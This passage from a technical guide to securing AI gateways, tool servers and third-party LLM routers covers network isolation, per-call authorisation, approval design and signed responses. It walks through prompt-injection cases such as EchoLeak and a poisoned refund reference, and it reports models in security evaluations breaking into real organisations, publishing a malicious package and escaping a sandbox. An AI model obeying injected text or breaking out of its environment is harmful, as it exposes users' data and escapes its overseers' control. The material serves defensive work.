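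If the agent is idle for five minutes, Agyn stops it and deletes its network identity. An attacker who had copied the certificate would then lose access to the overlay. But Agyn keeps the agent's files and attaches them to the next copy of the agent, so a malicious script among them could survive the restart.

Agyn runs each agent in a pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together. The agent and each MCP server run in separate containers, each with its own files and processes. Agyn gives a secret only to the container that uses it, usually an MCP server's, and never to the agent's. Malware in the mail server's container therefore couldn't read the billing server's key from that server's files or memory, whereas it could if both servers ran inside the gateway's process.

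The containers do share a loopback interface, which programs on one machine use to talk to each other. A compromised MCP server could try to call the others through it, so Benkovich and Valkov's statement that such a server has no view of the others is true only of their files and processes. Unless the other servers authenticate their callers, the compromised one might get them to use their secrets on its behalf. Ordinary Kubernetes network rules apply to the whole pod, so they can't separate the containers. An operator who needs a real segment for each tool server should run the riskiest ones in their own pods.

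The paper also claims that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or access unauthorised services. The claim about credentials is plausible because the agent's container never receives them, but the model can still misuse any tool it is allowed to call. The authors work at the company behind Agyn, and their evaluation compares Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but tests no attacks. They list finer rules on who may connect to each exposed service as unfinished work.

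### Allowed destinations and agents as bridges

An allowlist controls where data goes but not whose account receives it. An intruder in the gateway could open an account with one of the allowed model providers, use that account's key and upload stolen records there. This looks like a normal model call to the firewall. A proxy that decrypts outgoing traffic can replace any key the gateway supplies with the company's own, which keeps the data out of the intruder's account. But the proxy can also read all the traffic it decrypts, so it is another intermediary to protect.

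An intruder may not need an outgoing connection to steal data. In the Kestra case, the attackers' script saved the data it collected in Kestra's own storage, where anyone who could still use the exposed application might have downloaded it. Egress rules would not have stopped that download, but closing the management interface to outsiders would have.

Connectivity rules can stop an agent from contacting unapproved services, but Tran and colleagues note that even an agent nobody has hacked can share too much with an approved one. A patient's medical details may be appropriate for a health application but not for a restaurant-booking service, even if the agent may contact both. They propose checking each message's sender, recipient, task and type of information. This would require correctly labeled data, and they leave open how detailed the permissions for private information should be.

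Agents also connect segments that the network keeps apart. Errico and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that reads a ticket from an attacker. In the ticket, the attacker claims that solving the problem requires collecting logs from the company's data warehouses and uploading them to an outside address. The agent can reach these warehouses even though the attacker can't. Errico and colleagues cite Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world.

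In the example company, the support tickets and mail are behind one gateway and the data warehouse is behind another. An agent with access to both gateways could read a malicious ticket, query the warehouse and email the results to the attacker. The rule table would allow every connection, and each gateway's log would show only part of the attack.

The boundary therefore has to go around the agent as well as the servers. The company could give the agent that reads tickets an identity that only the second gateway accepts, and have a separate agent that never reads outside text handle warehouse questions. If the two agents can exchange free text, an attacker may be able to pass instructions from one to the other. A safer link would let the ticket agent request only a few fixed reports, with the customer's number as the only input.

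Some work needs all three parts of the trifecta. A support agent may have to read a complaint, look up the customer's orders and send a reply. The company can still limit the damage by letting the agent read only that customer's orders and reply only to the address on the customer's account. A firewall can't apply those limits because both depend on the content of the request.

### Isolation that nobody had tested

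In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests had been connected to the internet. The tests asked Claude models to break into fictional companies inside what Anthropic believed was a closed environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the environments. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

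Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity. Testing the environment's outgoing connections before the first run would have taken far less work than these reviews. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

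Weak outgoing controls can also hurt a company that had no part in the original mistake. In one incident, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that installs packages to scan them for malware. The package sent out that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems. A machine that routinely runs untrusted code should hold no useful credentials and should be unable to contact unknown addresses.

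Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to allow connections only to the model's own interface, keep the key for that interface outside the environment, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. A later check of its own environments found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

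A correct configuration can also fail. That July, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Testing for open routes would catch a mistake like Anthropic's, but operators also need monitoring and a second barrier for an escape like OpenAI's.

### Tests from inside each segment

The operator should try forbidden connections from inside each segment, using the same container and account as the real program.

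| Run from | Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A machine without a certificate | Connect to the gateway's request port | Refused before the gateway reads anything |
| An office laptop with a valid administrator key | Open the management interface | No connection |
| Gateway and each tool server | Contact a test server that the company owns on the internet, by name and by number | Blocked and logged |
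| Gateway and each tool server | Look up an invented name in a domain that the company owns | The question never reaches that domain's DNS server |
| Gateway and each tool server | Request credentials from the cloud metadata service | No reply |
| Gateway and each tool server | Look for a Kubernetes token and list the cluster's secrets | No token and no connection |
| Each tool server | Connect to the other tool servers, the database and the key store | Blocked and logged |
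| Gateway | Read, change or delete an old log entry | Refused |
| An agent's code sandbox | Call a model or tool without using the gateway | Blocked and logged |

Every test needs a comparison connection that should succeed. If the gateway can't reach the company's test server, the firewall may be working or the server may be switched off. The tester can tell which by connecting to the same server from a machine that has permission. The tests should cover both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, because some networks filter only IPv4, the older version. Microsoft found an IPv6 address among those that the Kestra attackers' mining software used.

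Fixed tests will miss routes that nobody thought of. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape under close human supervision. The partners should do this without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. An operator could use a capable agent in the same way on a copy of the gateway's network that contains no real keys or customer data.

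The fixed tests take seconds, so the operator can run them whenever the gateway, its tools or the network rules change, and once a day in case someone changes a setting by hand. A new version that fails should not receive traffic. If a gateway already in use fails, the operator should first close the open route, then look into why it was open and check the logs for anyone who used it.

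## Authorising each tool call

A gateway's network can pass all of those tests and still carry a harmful tool call, because a firewall doesn't check what the call does. Narrowly scoped tokens leave the same gap, since a token that permits refunds also permits incorrect ones. The gateway therefore has to check more than the caller's identity before allowing each call.

### Genuine credentials, an attacker's instructions

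Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and files. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs reported a flaw in it, later named EchoLeak (Willison, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that an outsider needed only to send an email containing instructions for the model. Copilot could then put private data from the employee's session into the address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image without a click, which sent the data out through a Microsoft service.

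The attacker did not need to steal a credential, because Copilot was acting with a genuine employee's access. The attack also got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removes links, and a list of permitted domains. Microsoft fixed the flaw before its public disclosure, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it.

A gateway that checked only tool calls would have missed EchoLeak, because the data left when the answer appeared on screen. An operator should treat anything that makes a program fetch a URL, such as an image or link preview, as an outgoing action that needs its own check.

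A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, described a similar weakness, a chain of three flaws in the same product's enterprise search feature. One click on a crafted link could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The link pointed to a real Microsoft domain, so filters that judge a link by its domain were unlikely to stop it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026).

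Better models haven't removed the problem. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, records successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) relays reports from Google and Forcepoint of attackers using the technique against AI systems in everyday use.

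If an agent can send messages, an attacker can use it to steal data without a trick involving images. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test in which Zenity Labs built a copy of a customer-service agent and emailed it malicious instructions. The agent replied to the attacker with customer data from Salesforce. Microsoft issued a fix within two months. According to Zenity's account, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the fix seemed to consist mainly of classifiers that filtered out the malicious text.

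Krakauer and Schaad suggest two questions that show why such a fix is weak: can a developer write a test that proves the control works, and can an attacker get around it without finding a bug? A classifier does badly on both because an attacker can always try new wording. A control that restricts a support agent to reading one customer's records and replying only to that customer does well on both.

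### One policy and two refunds

One of the invented company's billing tools issues refunds. Suppose a finance employee opens a refund case for invoice 2291 in the billing application and asks an agent to handle it. While looking through the customer's payments, the agent finds an instruction the customer typed into a payment reference, telling it to refund invoice 7714 as well, although nobody has disputed that invoice. The agent obeys and requests both refunds, and the gateway checks the two requests against the same policy.

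| Check | Rule | €180 on invoice 2291 | €95 on invoice 7714 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Only the billing agent, acting for finance staff, can see or call the refund tool | Pass | Pass |
| User | The employee may refund this customer | Pass | Pass |
| Task | The employee's open case names the invoice | Pass | Fail |
| Data | Any message to the customer comes from a fixed list | Pass | Not reached |
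| Arguments | The amount is no more than the customer paid, and the money returns to the original payment method | Pass | Not reached |
| Approval | A second finance employee approves refunds over €100 | Approved | Not reached |
| Decision recorded | Every call | Allowed | Refused, wrong task |

The second call comes from a properly authenticated agent acting for an employee who has the right to make it, and the amount is too small to need approval, so only the task check catches it. For that check to work, the billing application itself has to send the case number to the gateway. If the model could state the purpose of its own call, the attacker could make it state a false one.

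The data rule prevents the agent from putting confidential text in a refund message. Tools that read data need a different rule. The gateway can label each source by sensitivity and, once a session has read confidential records, block calls to any tool that sends free text outside the company. This is too strict for a support agent that has to answer customers, so a rule about recipients works better there.

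Argument checks should list what a call may contain and reject everything else, including unknown fields. LiteLLM's checks instead used a list of forbidden settings, which made it possible to redirect its model calls. Listing permitted values can also keep a plant controller's settings within physical limits.

The policy still allows some misuse. If the employee meant to refund €40 on invoice 2291, a misled agent could refund €95 and pass every check. The company could put the exact amount in the case, but once a case fixes every argument, the agent has little left to decide. A daily limit of €1,000 for the agent would cap the loss from misuse the other rules don't prevent.

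An intruder who controls the gateway can skip the policy, and a hostile gateway operator could rewrite a call after someone approves it. The billing system should therefore enforce the most important rules itself, in this case those on the amount and payment method.

The record of each tool call should include the employee, the agent, the case, the tool, the arguments, the policy version and the name of any approver. It has to cover allowed calls as well as refused ones, because a refund of €95 instead of €40 would appear in the log only as a successful call.

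### Hiding tools from the model

Many developers handle the first check in the table by telling the model which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this approach on 200 tasks designed to get a model to use a tool from the wrong department. Some tasks named or implied the forbidden action, while others claimed special authority or began with a harmless request. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools at a time.

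Each model did the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it had no guidance. In the second, its prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the tool list before it reached the model. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Rules in the prompt | Filtering proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
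| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5. Without guidance, it chose a forbidden tool in 96% of the tasks that included such a claim. In one of these tasks, the user claimed to be the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent $5,000 refund. Rules in the prompt cut the rate to 22%.

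These rates probably overstate how often the models would break the rules in ordinary use, because Uppala required them to pick a tool every time. In a separate experiment, the models could decline. Each received 100 requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy, with only the prompt to restrain it. Haiku called no tool in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. All three models are also far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The case against relying on prompts doesn't depend on the exact percentages, though, because an operator can't tell in advance which model will ignore the rules or when.

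The zero in the last column follows from the design. A model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list, so 200 more tasks would have given the same result. The proxy checks permission again when a call arrives. An operator needs both checks because hiding a tool doesn't disable it, and the model might invent a tool name or copy one from an attacker's text.

Filtering does not address the misuse of permitted tools. Uppala's proxy grants access by broad labels such as "payments", so an agent that needs to look up a payment may also see the tool that refunds it unless someone adds finer labels. Uppala also excludes from scope malicious tool descriptions, stolen signing keys and agents that pass work to other agents with wider permissions.

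Filtering added little delay. In tests on a single machine with no network delay, the proxy took 1.5 milliseconds to filter a typical request for the tool list, although the slowest 5% took more than 2.5 milliseconds. It denied none of the authorised calls that the models attempted. When filtering replaced prompt rules, success on harmless tasks rose from 77.9% to 82.1% for Llama but fell from 60.7% to 48.6% for Qwen, so an operator should also test ordinary work before switching.

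### Finding tools on demand

Some gateways show the model fewer tools for a different reason, to save space in its prompt. They give the model a few search functions for looking up tools when it needs them. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three such gateways with four that list every tool at the start. Each gateway ran with its default settings on 150 harmless tasks, 150 attacks through the user's own prompt and 150 indirect attacks, in which the malicious text came from a tool or data.

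| Agent | Harmless tasks completed, all tools listed | Harmless tasks completed, tools on demand | Indirect attacks that succeeded, all tools listed | Indirect attacks that succeeded, tools on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's agent software | 87.2% | 85.1% | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's agent software | 75.3% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw | 86.7% | 71.8% | 42.5% | 15.6% |

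The first row is the fairest comparison, because the agent did its ordinary work about equally well with both designs. Much of the larger improvement from tools on demand in the second row came from GPT-5.1 failing at the user's tasks as well as the attacker's, because it often skipped the search and called tools that didn't exist. With one gateway, Enkrypt, it completed only 23.3% of the harmless tasks.

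With GPT-5.4, the gap between the two designs came from malicious tools. When the attacker's text was in the data that a tool returned, the designs' attack success rates differed by no more than about three percentage points. This makes sense because a gateway that lists fewer tools shows the model fewer malicious descriptions but passes on the same emails and records. Attacks through the user's prompt also succeeded about equally often, at 44.2% and 44.7%.

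Zheng and colleagues ran each test once, and the average for tools on demand covers only three products. These products' indirect attack rates with GPT-5.4 ranged from 21.3% for Bifrost to 38.0% for Enkrypt. Without Bifrost, the average would be about 36%, and the gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to less than 12. Bifrost did better partly because it shortens tool descriptions, which cut off some of the malicious text. An operator could get the same benefit by having the gateway show the model descriptions the company has written or reviewed instead of those the server supplies.

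Searching for tools is no substitute for authorisation, because the agent can still find and call anything in the catalogue. Almost a third of the indirect attacks succeeded even with the better design. The best reason to choose it may be that it uses fewer tokens when the catalogue is large. With 1,500 irrelevant tools added, GPT-5.4 processed an average of 233,300 tokens per turn when the gateway listed everything and 12,600 when it didn't. With none added, listing everything was faster, at 20.8 seconds per task against 30.1.

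### Confining servers and admitting them

A tool server can do harm without the model's involvement. Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine with all of that user's permissions, so a malicious calendar server could read login keys from the disk. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permission system modelled on Android's. Each server comes with a manifest declaring the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves specific resources, such as one folder or one web address, and the server runs in a container that blocks access to everything else.

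Bühler and colleagues tried this on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. AgentBound stopped nine, one only partly. When a maps server secretly switched to an attacker's address, the container blocked the connection. In a case that AgentBound missed, a clock tool's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool. The transfer tool was working within its permissions, so the container did not block the transfers.

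The container adds a few hundred milliseconds when a server starts and less than a millisecond per operation after that. However, AgentBound installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so malicious code that runs during installation might be able to send data out. An operator should therefore install packages in advance in an environment that holds no secrets.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) considers an agent that needs to search Gmail and draft replies but should never delete the mailbox. The tool server publishes a short signed document stating who runs it and how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before any call, the agent's host checks the signature against a fixed set of trusted keys. The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses any others, even if the server advertises them. Unlike hardware attestation, the signature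 doesn't prove which program the server is running.

Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the system. In the company's tests, a language model produced 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host refused them all. The host accepts only exact names and valid signatures, so these results are less impressive than their size suggests. A smaller set of attacks was more useful because it exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a document to its server's address.

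| Attack | AgentBound | Attested admission |
|---|---|---|
| A local server reads login keys from the disk | Blocked | Not covered |
| A server sends data to an unapproved address | Blocked | Not covered |
| A misled agent contacts an unapproved server | Not covered | Blocked, or only a warning in the open edition |
| A misled agent calls a deletion tool that isn't on the list | Blocked only if the server lacks the access it needs to delete | Blocked |
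| A misled agent misuses a permitted tool | Not blocked | Not blocked |

AgentBound suits servers that a company runs itself. Metere's tool lists also work for servers that other companies run, and a company can adopt them without waiting for anyone else. The signed documents are less useful for now because public servers don't publish them. For Gmail, Enclawed relies on its own signed configuration instead.

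Neither design would have refused the refund on invoice 7714, because it used a permitted tool on an approved server. Metere's list of audit events has an entry for a refused tool but none that names an allowed tool, so an operator would need to add one.

### When a person has to approve

Some actions are harmful enough, and hard enough to undo, that a person should confirm them. Claw Times (2026) reports that Salesforce turned on human confirmation by default for emails its agents send, after the security firm Capsule demonstrated a prompt injection attack. Capsule also found that Microsoft's patch for a similar flaw in Copilot Studio didn't fully prevent data theft. A confirmation step can still work when a filter fails, if the person reads what they are approving.

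People asked to approve tool calls may stop reading the requests if they come too often. Suppose each of the invented company's 800 employees has an agent that makes ten changes a day. Asking for approval of every change would produce 8,000 requests a day, which would take more than 33 hours of staff time at 15 seconds each. If an attack produced one malicious request every 20 working days, that would be one request in 160,000. People who have approved thousands of harmless requests are unlikely to examine the next one closely.

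If the company required approval for only the riskiest 1% of changes, there would be 80 requests a day, taking 20 minutes in total. One in 1,600 would be malicious, assuming the riskiest 1% included the attack. That is still rare, but each approver would have time to look at the requests. An attacker may respond by keeping every refund below €100, which is another reason for a daily limit.

The company can avoid many approvals by making actions reversible. The gateway could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or move deleted files to storage that it can't erase. These measures only help if someone notices the mistake in time, so payments and messages containing sensitive data may still need approval first.

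The gateway should build the approval screen from the call's actual arguments, because a summary by the model could repeat an attacker's explanation. For a refund, the approver needs to see the customer, the invoice, the amount and where the money will go, with anything unusual at the top. The approval should be valid for one use of that exact call and expire within minutes. It should come from the approver's own logged-in account, since anyone can claim in a chat to be the chief financial officer.

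AgentBound shows how easily consent requests can accumulate. Permissions that change from one run to the next, such as access to a different folder, need new consent each time. In the security tests, a tester gave that consent, so the results don't show what a busy employee would do. A company can find out by telling approvers to expect tests, then occasionally sending them a harmless fake request that they should reject. If approvers accept most of the fakes, the company should cut the number of requests before it adds more training.

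### Keeping the policy current

A policy becomes outdated when a server adds a tool or an employee changes jobs. New tools should stay hidden until someone has reviewed them, because most MCP hosts enable them automatically. Metere warns that a server can also show a harmless tool during the first check and alter it afterwards, but leaves this problem to a separate monitoring system. A simple defence is to store a fingerprint of each tool's description and parameters at review, then suspend the tool if either changes. This won't detect a change in the server's behaviour if the description and parameters stay the same.

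AI can help write the first draft of a permission manifest. Bühler and colleagues used models to generate manifests from the code of 296 popular MCP servers. They report 80.9% accuracy based on developers' reviews, but from only about 21 verdicts, because most of the 96 projects they contacted never replied. In a closer check of 48 servers, 96.5% of individual entries matched those that two of the researchers had written by hand. However, most entries recorded that a server didn't need a particular permission, and only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely.

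Most of the errors were missing permissions, which users would soon notice because the server wouldn't work properly. Users don't complain about unnecessary permissions, so a reviewer should look for them first. One developer objected that a manifest let the server read every environment variable when it needed only a few. AgentBound would have narrowed this access when the server ran, but only by asking the user another question.

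The two refund calls can also serve as permanent tests. Whenever someone edits the policy, the company should check that the gateway still allows the first call and refuses the second. It should also add a new pair of test calls for each mistake it finds. Each tool needs a named person to review refused calls, because employees who can't get legitimate work through the gateway will look for a way around it. Any exception that person grants should have an expiry date.

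## Using a gateway whose operator may be hostile

Rules about tool calls protect users only if the gateway's operator is willing to enforce them. A company that runs its own gateway can usually assume that willingness, but many developers send their agents' requests through a third-party gateway, often called an LLM router. These routers offer one API key for many models, lower prices, and access in regions where the model providers restrict their service. Switching can be as simple as changing a web address in the agent's settings.

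### Encryption that ends at the router

As with any AI gateway, the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens another to the provider. The router's operator can therefore read every prompt, file and password that passes through and change the model's answer on the way back. Stricter certificate checks wouldn't help. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) points out that they can prove the agent reached the router it chose, but not that the router passed on the provider's answer unchanged.

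Tool calls are the most dangerous thing for a hostile router to change. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, and the model answers with a command to install a common software package. If the router substitutes a malicious package, the command is still valid, and the agent may run it with all of the developer's permissions. Even a model that resists all prompt injection can't prevent this, because the router changes the answer after it leaves the provider.

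A router can also use a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial model services in which 45.83% of the endpoints failed a model identity check. The audit found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, so some published results may describe the wrong model.

Routers can also form chains. A developer might buy access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, and the reseller might get its keys from a larger aggregator. The aggregator sends requests through OpenRouter, a commercial service that provides access to hundreds of models, and OpenRouter passes them to the company hosting the model. Every operator in the chain can read and alter the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller and can't see the others. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that one compromised router can change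 a tool call without the rest of the chain detecting it.

### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router, executed every returned tool call in a sandbox, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also planted secrets in the traffic, including a cryptocurrency wallet key and Amazon cloud credentials that would alert them when used.

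| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to use an attacker's command or package | 1 | 8 |
| Made such changes only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet, which held less than $50 | 0 | 1 |

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study but counts 18 routers that abused credentials. This count apparently adds the router that emptied the wallet to the 17 that used Amazon credentials, which is correct only if that router wasn't already one of the 17.

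All of these counts are minimums. An operator who copied a credential and saved it for later would have looked honest. One router altered tool calls only after 50 requests, and another did so only in Rust or Go projects where the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A short test would have missed both, and other routers may have altered calls only under conditions the researchers never tested.

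The results don't show that paying makes a router safe. One of the 28 paid routers altered tool calls, a slightly higher rate than among the free ones. No paid router used the planted credentials, but even if paid routers did this as often as free ones, there would be about a 30% chance of finding no cases in a sample of 28.

The malicious share that Liu and colleagues found, nine of 428 routers or about 2%, can't be generalized to all AI gateways. Their sample mostly represents a commodity resale market, largely in Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates account for most of the free routers. They didn't test OpenRouter, gateways that companies run for themselves, or invitation-only services. The study is good evidence that malicious routers exist and that testing can't prove a particular router is safe, but weak evidence about how common malicious routers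 are outside that market.

### Honest routers and other people's sessions

An honest router operator may still pass traffic to someone dishonest. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could see the contents of more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had taken the key.

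They also set up decoy routers with weak security on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other operators then began using them to carry real customers' requests. About two billion tokens passed through them, and the traffic included 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, or 91%, the agent ran tools without asking for approval. A malicious operator could have changed a command in any of the 401 and expected it to run.

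That share covers only people whose requests ended up on badly secured relays, and Codex users in general may be more careful. But these users probably didn't know the decoys existed. Checking the reputation of the router they signed up with reveals nothing about the routers behind it.

### Defences on the user's own machine

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can install without help from the router or the provider. An allowlist gate blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A log records the requests, the responses and the router's address for later investigation.

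| Defence | Altered commands caught | Substituted packages caught | Conditional attacks caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Log | None, records only | None, records only | None, records only | None |

The gate got its perfect score on the researchers' own artificial samples. In a simple follow-up test, attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time. The gate is still worth having because it stops careless attackers and adds little overhead, but it needs a list of packages as well as domains. Screening is harder to recommend because, when the researchers adjusted it to flag only 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost no substituted packages.

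The log takes about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, so a million calls would fill less than 1.3 gigabytes. After an attack, the user can use it to find which sessions used the router and which credentials to replace, though it can't prevent the attack. The user should keep the log where the router can't reach it and remove secrets from entries before saving them.

Fu and colleagues found much weaker protection when they tried a wider range of attacks. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running malicious code, inserting bugs, stealing private data and tampering with the software supply chain. They inserted each call into recorded sessions of three real programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per setup. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls under any of the built-in settings tested.

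One of those settings, Claude Code's planning mode, is meant to limit the agent to reading, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, so it doesn't stop a call that the router adds afterwards. Other settings ask a model to review risky calls, but the review passes through the same router. The researchers left out settings in which a person approves each call, so the results don't show whether a careful human reviewer would catch the added calls.

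Adding an allowlist to Claude Code stopped between 30.8% and 44.1% of the malicious calls, depending on how the router disguised them. The earlier test's figure was 100%, and the difference is probably due to the choice of attacks. A list of domains and packages can't detect a bug inserted into a file. Between 30% and 44% of everything the list blocked was harmless.

Fu and colleagues then added separate AI reviewers that contacted their providers directly. These reviewers stopped between 39.1% and 64.4% of attacks. Stronger models might do better than the four tested, but a team that can reach a provider directly for reviews could often send the agent's own requests that way too.

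Users are unlikely to notice the attacks from the quality of the agent's work. Across four models, the share of tasks completed fell by 0.91 to 7.28 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. None of these defences prevents theft. A router that only copies secrets leaves no trace in the traffic, so users have to keep credentials out of prompts, tool results and any file the agent reads.

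### A router that can't read the traffic

If a router's operator can't read the text passing through it, they can't search it for passwords or change a command to their advantage. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a router built on this principle. AEGIS handles text only inside an enclave, an isolated environment whose memory even the machine's administrator can't read or change. The rest of the router runs on an ordinary host that users don't have to trust.

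A request goes through these steps:

1. The operator publishes the enclave program's source code, along with build instructions that always produce an identical program, and records the release in a public log.
2. The user, or a coding agent working for them, reads the code, builds the program and saves its fingerprint.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the user's side sends the enclave a random number and gets back an attestation. It checks the hardware platform's signature, the random number, the program's fingerprint and the certificate for the current connection.
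4. If any check fails, the user's program sends nothing. If they all pass, it sends the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The enclave gives the host the caller's gateway key and the name of the model. The host chooses an account and returns its provider key and the name of an approved destination, but it can't supply a network address.
6. The enclave finds the destination's address in a list built into its own program, forwards the prompt unchanged and returns the answer piece by piece. It then reports the number of tokens to the host for billing.

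AEGIS improves on existing attested gateways mainly by letting users verify the enclave before they send their text. According to Xie and colleagues, existing gateways allow this check only after the text is sent, when it is too late to withhold it. They also run much more code inside the enclave. The trusted relay in AEGIS has 851 lines of code. A broader count gives 1,236, compared with 10,434 for the closest open-source alternative.

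A program that short is realistic to review. When Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in the code, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. A malicious author would hide a flaw more carefully, though. Reviewers also have to check the enclave toolkit and system software underneath, which aren't included in the 851 lines.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, while the model took roughly a second to answer. The same relay added 3.7 milliseconds without an enclave, so the enclave accounted for 2 milliseconds of the delay. The delay rose to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request. In tests, all 100 requests to each of three real services succeeded.

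The attacks from the router study all worked on an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them because its design never gives the host the text. This protection depends on the enclave hardware and its attestations being sound, and researchers have broken other kinds of enclave before. It also depends on the reviewed program doing what its reviewers think it does, the model provider being honest, and the authorities that issue website certificates not issuing a false one for the provider's address.

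The host still learns the size and timing of each message. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers reconstructed parts of AI answers from such information, and that a router's operator could do so more easily than an outsider. Padding the messages inside the enclave would hide their sizes, but the prototype doesn't do this. The host can also refuse requests or misreport usage.

The protection also covers only one stage of a chain. One of the three services in the tests was OpenRouter, itself a router that reads the text it receives, so a user should check the enclave's list of destinations as carefully as its code.

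Hiding prompts from the gateway also prevents an honest operator from filtering them, checking a refund's amount or logging a tool call's arguments. Those functions would have to move to the user's machine, the tool or the enclave, and adding them to the enclave would make its program longer and harder to review.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) applies that last approach to a different problem, a gateway that both chooses the provider and issues the bill. Its enclave limits each request to providers the user has authorised and switches to a backup only after a permitted kind of failure. The enclave then signs a receipt covering the route, the usage reported by the provider, the agreed price and the full response. The prototype has completed 30 live requests, but none needed more than one route, so switching to a backup has not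 yet been tested live.

### Signatures from the model provider

The model provider could make alteration detectable without special hardware at the router. Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign the model's name, the tool, the arguments, the reason the answer ended and a random number chosen by the user's software. The software would check the signature before running the tool, and the check would fail if a router had changed the command.

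*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) describes a version of response signing in which the provider signs only the parts of a response that cause an action. A gateway could then reformat the explanation around a command without breaking the signature. The paper says that roughly 88% of mainstream agents send their traffic through a relay chosen by the user, so the signatures would be widely useful.

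A signature on the response alone leaves a gap, because the router can also change the question. If it adds a malicious instruction to the prompt, the provider may sign a genuine answer to the altered request. Guan closes this gap by tying the answer to the request that the user sent. For an answer that arrives in *n* pieces, the calculation works roughly like this, where H is a function that turns data into a short fingerprint:

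C₀ = H(request)

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁, H(i, piece i))

The provider signs the final value, Cₙ. Since each value depends on the one before it, adding, removing, changing or reordering any piece produces a different Cₙ. So does changing the request. A gateway with a legitimate reason to edit requests, such as adding a company's policy text, can sign a receipt for the edit. The user decides which gateways to trust with such edits.

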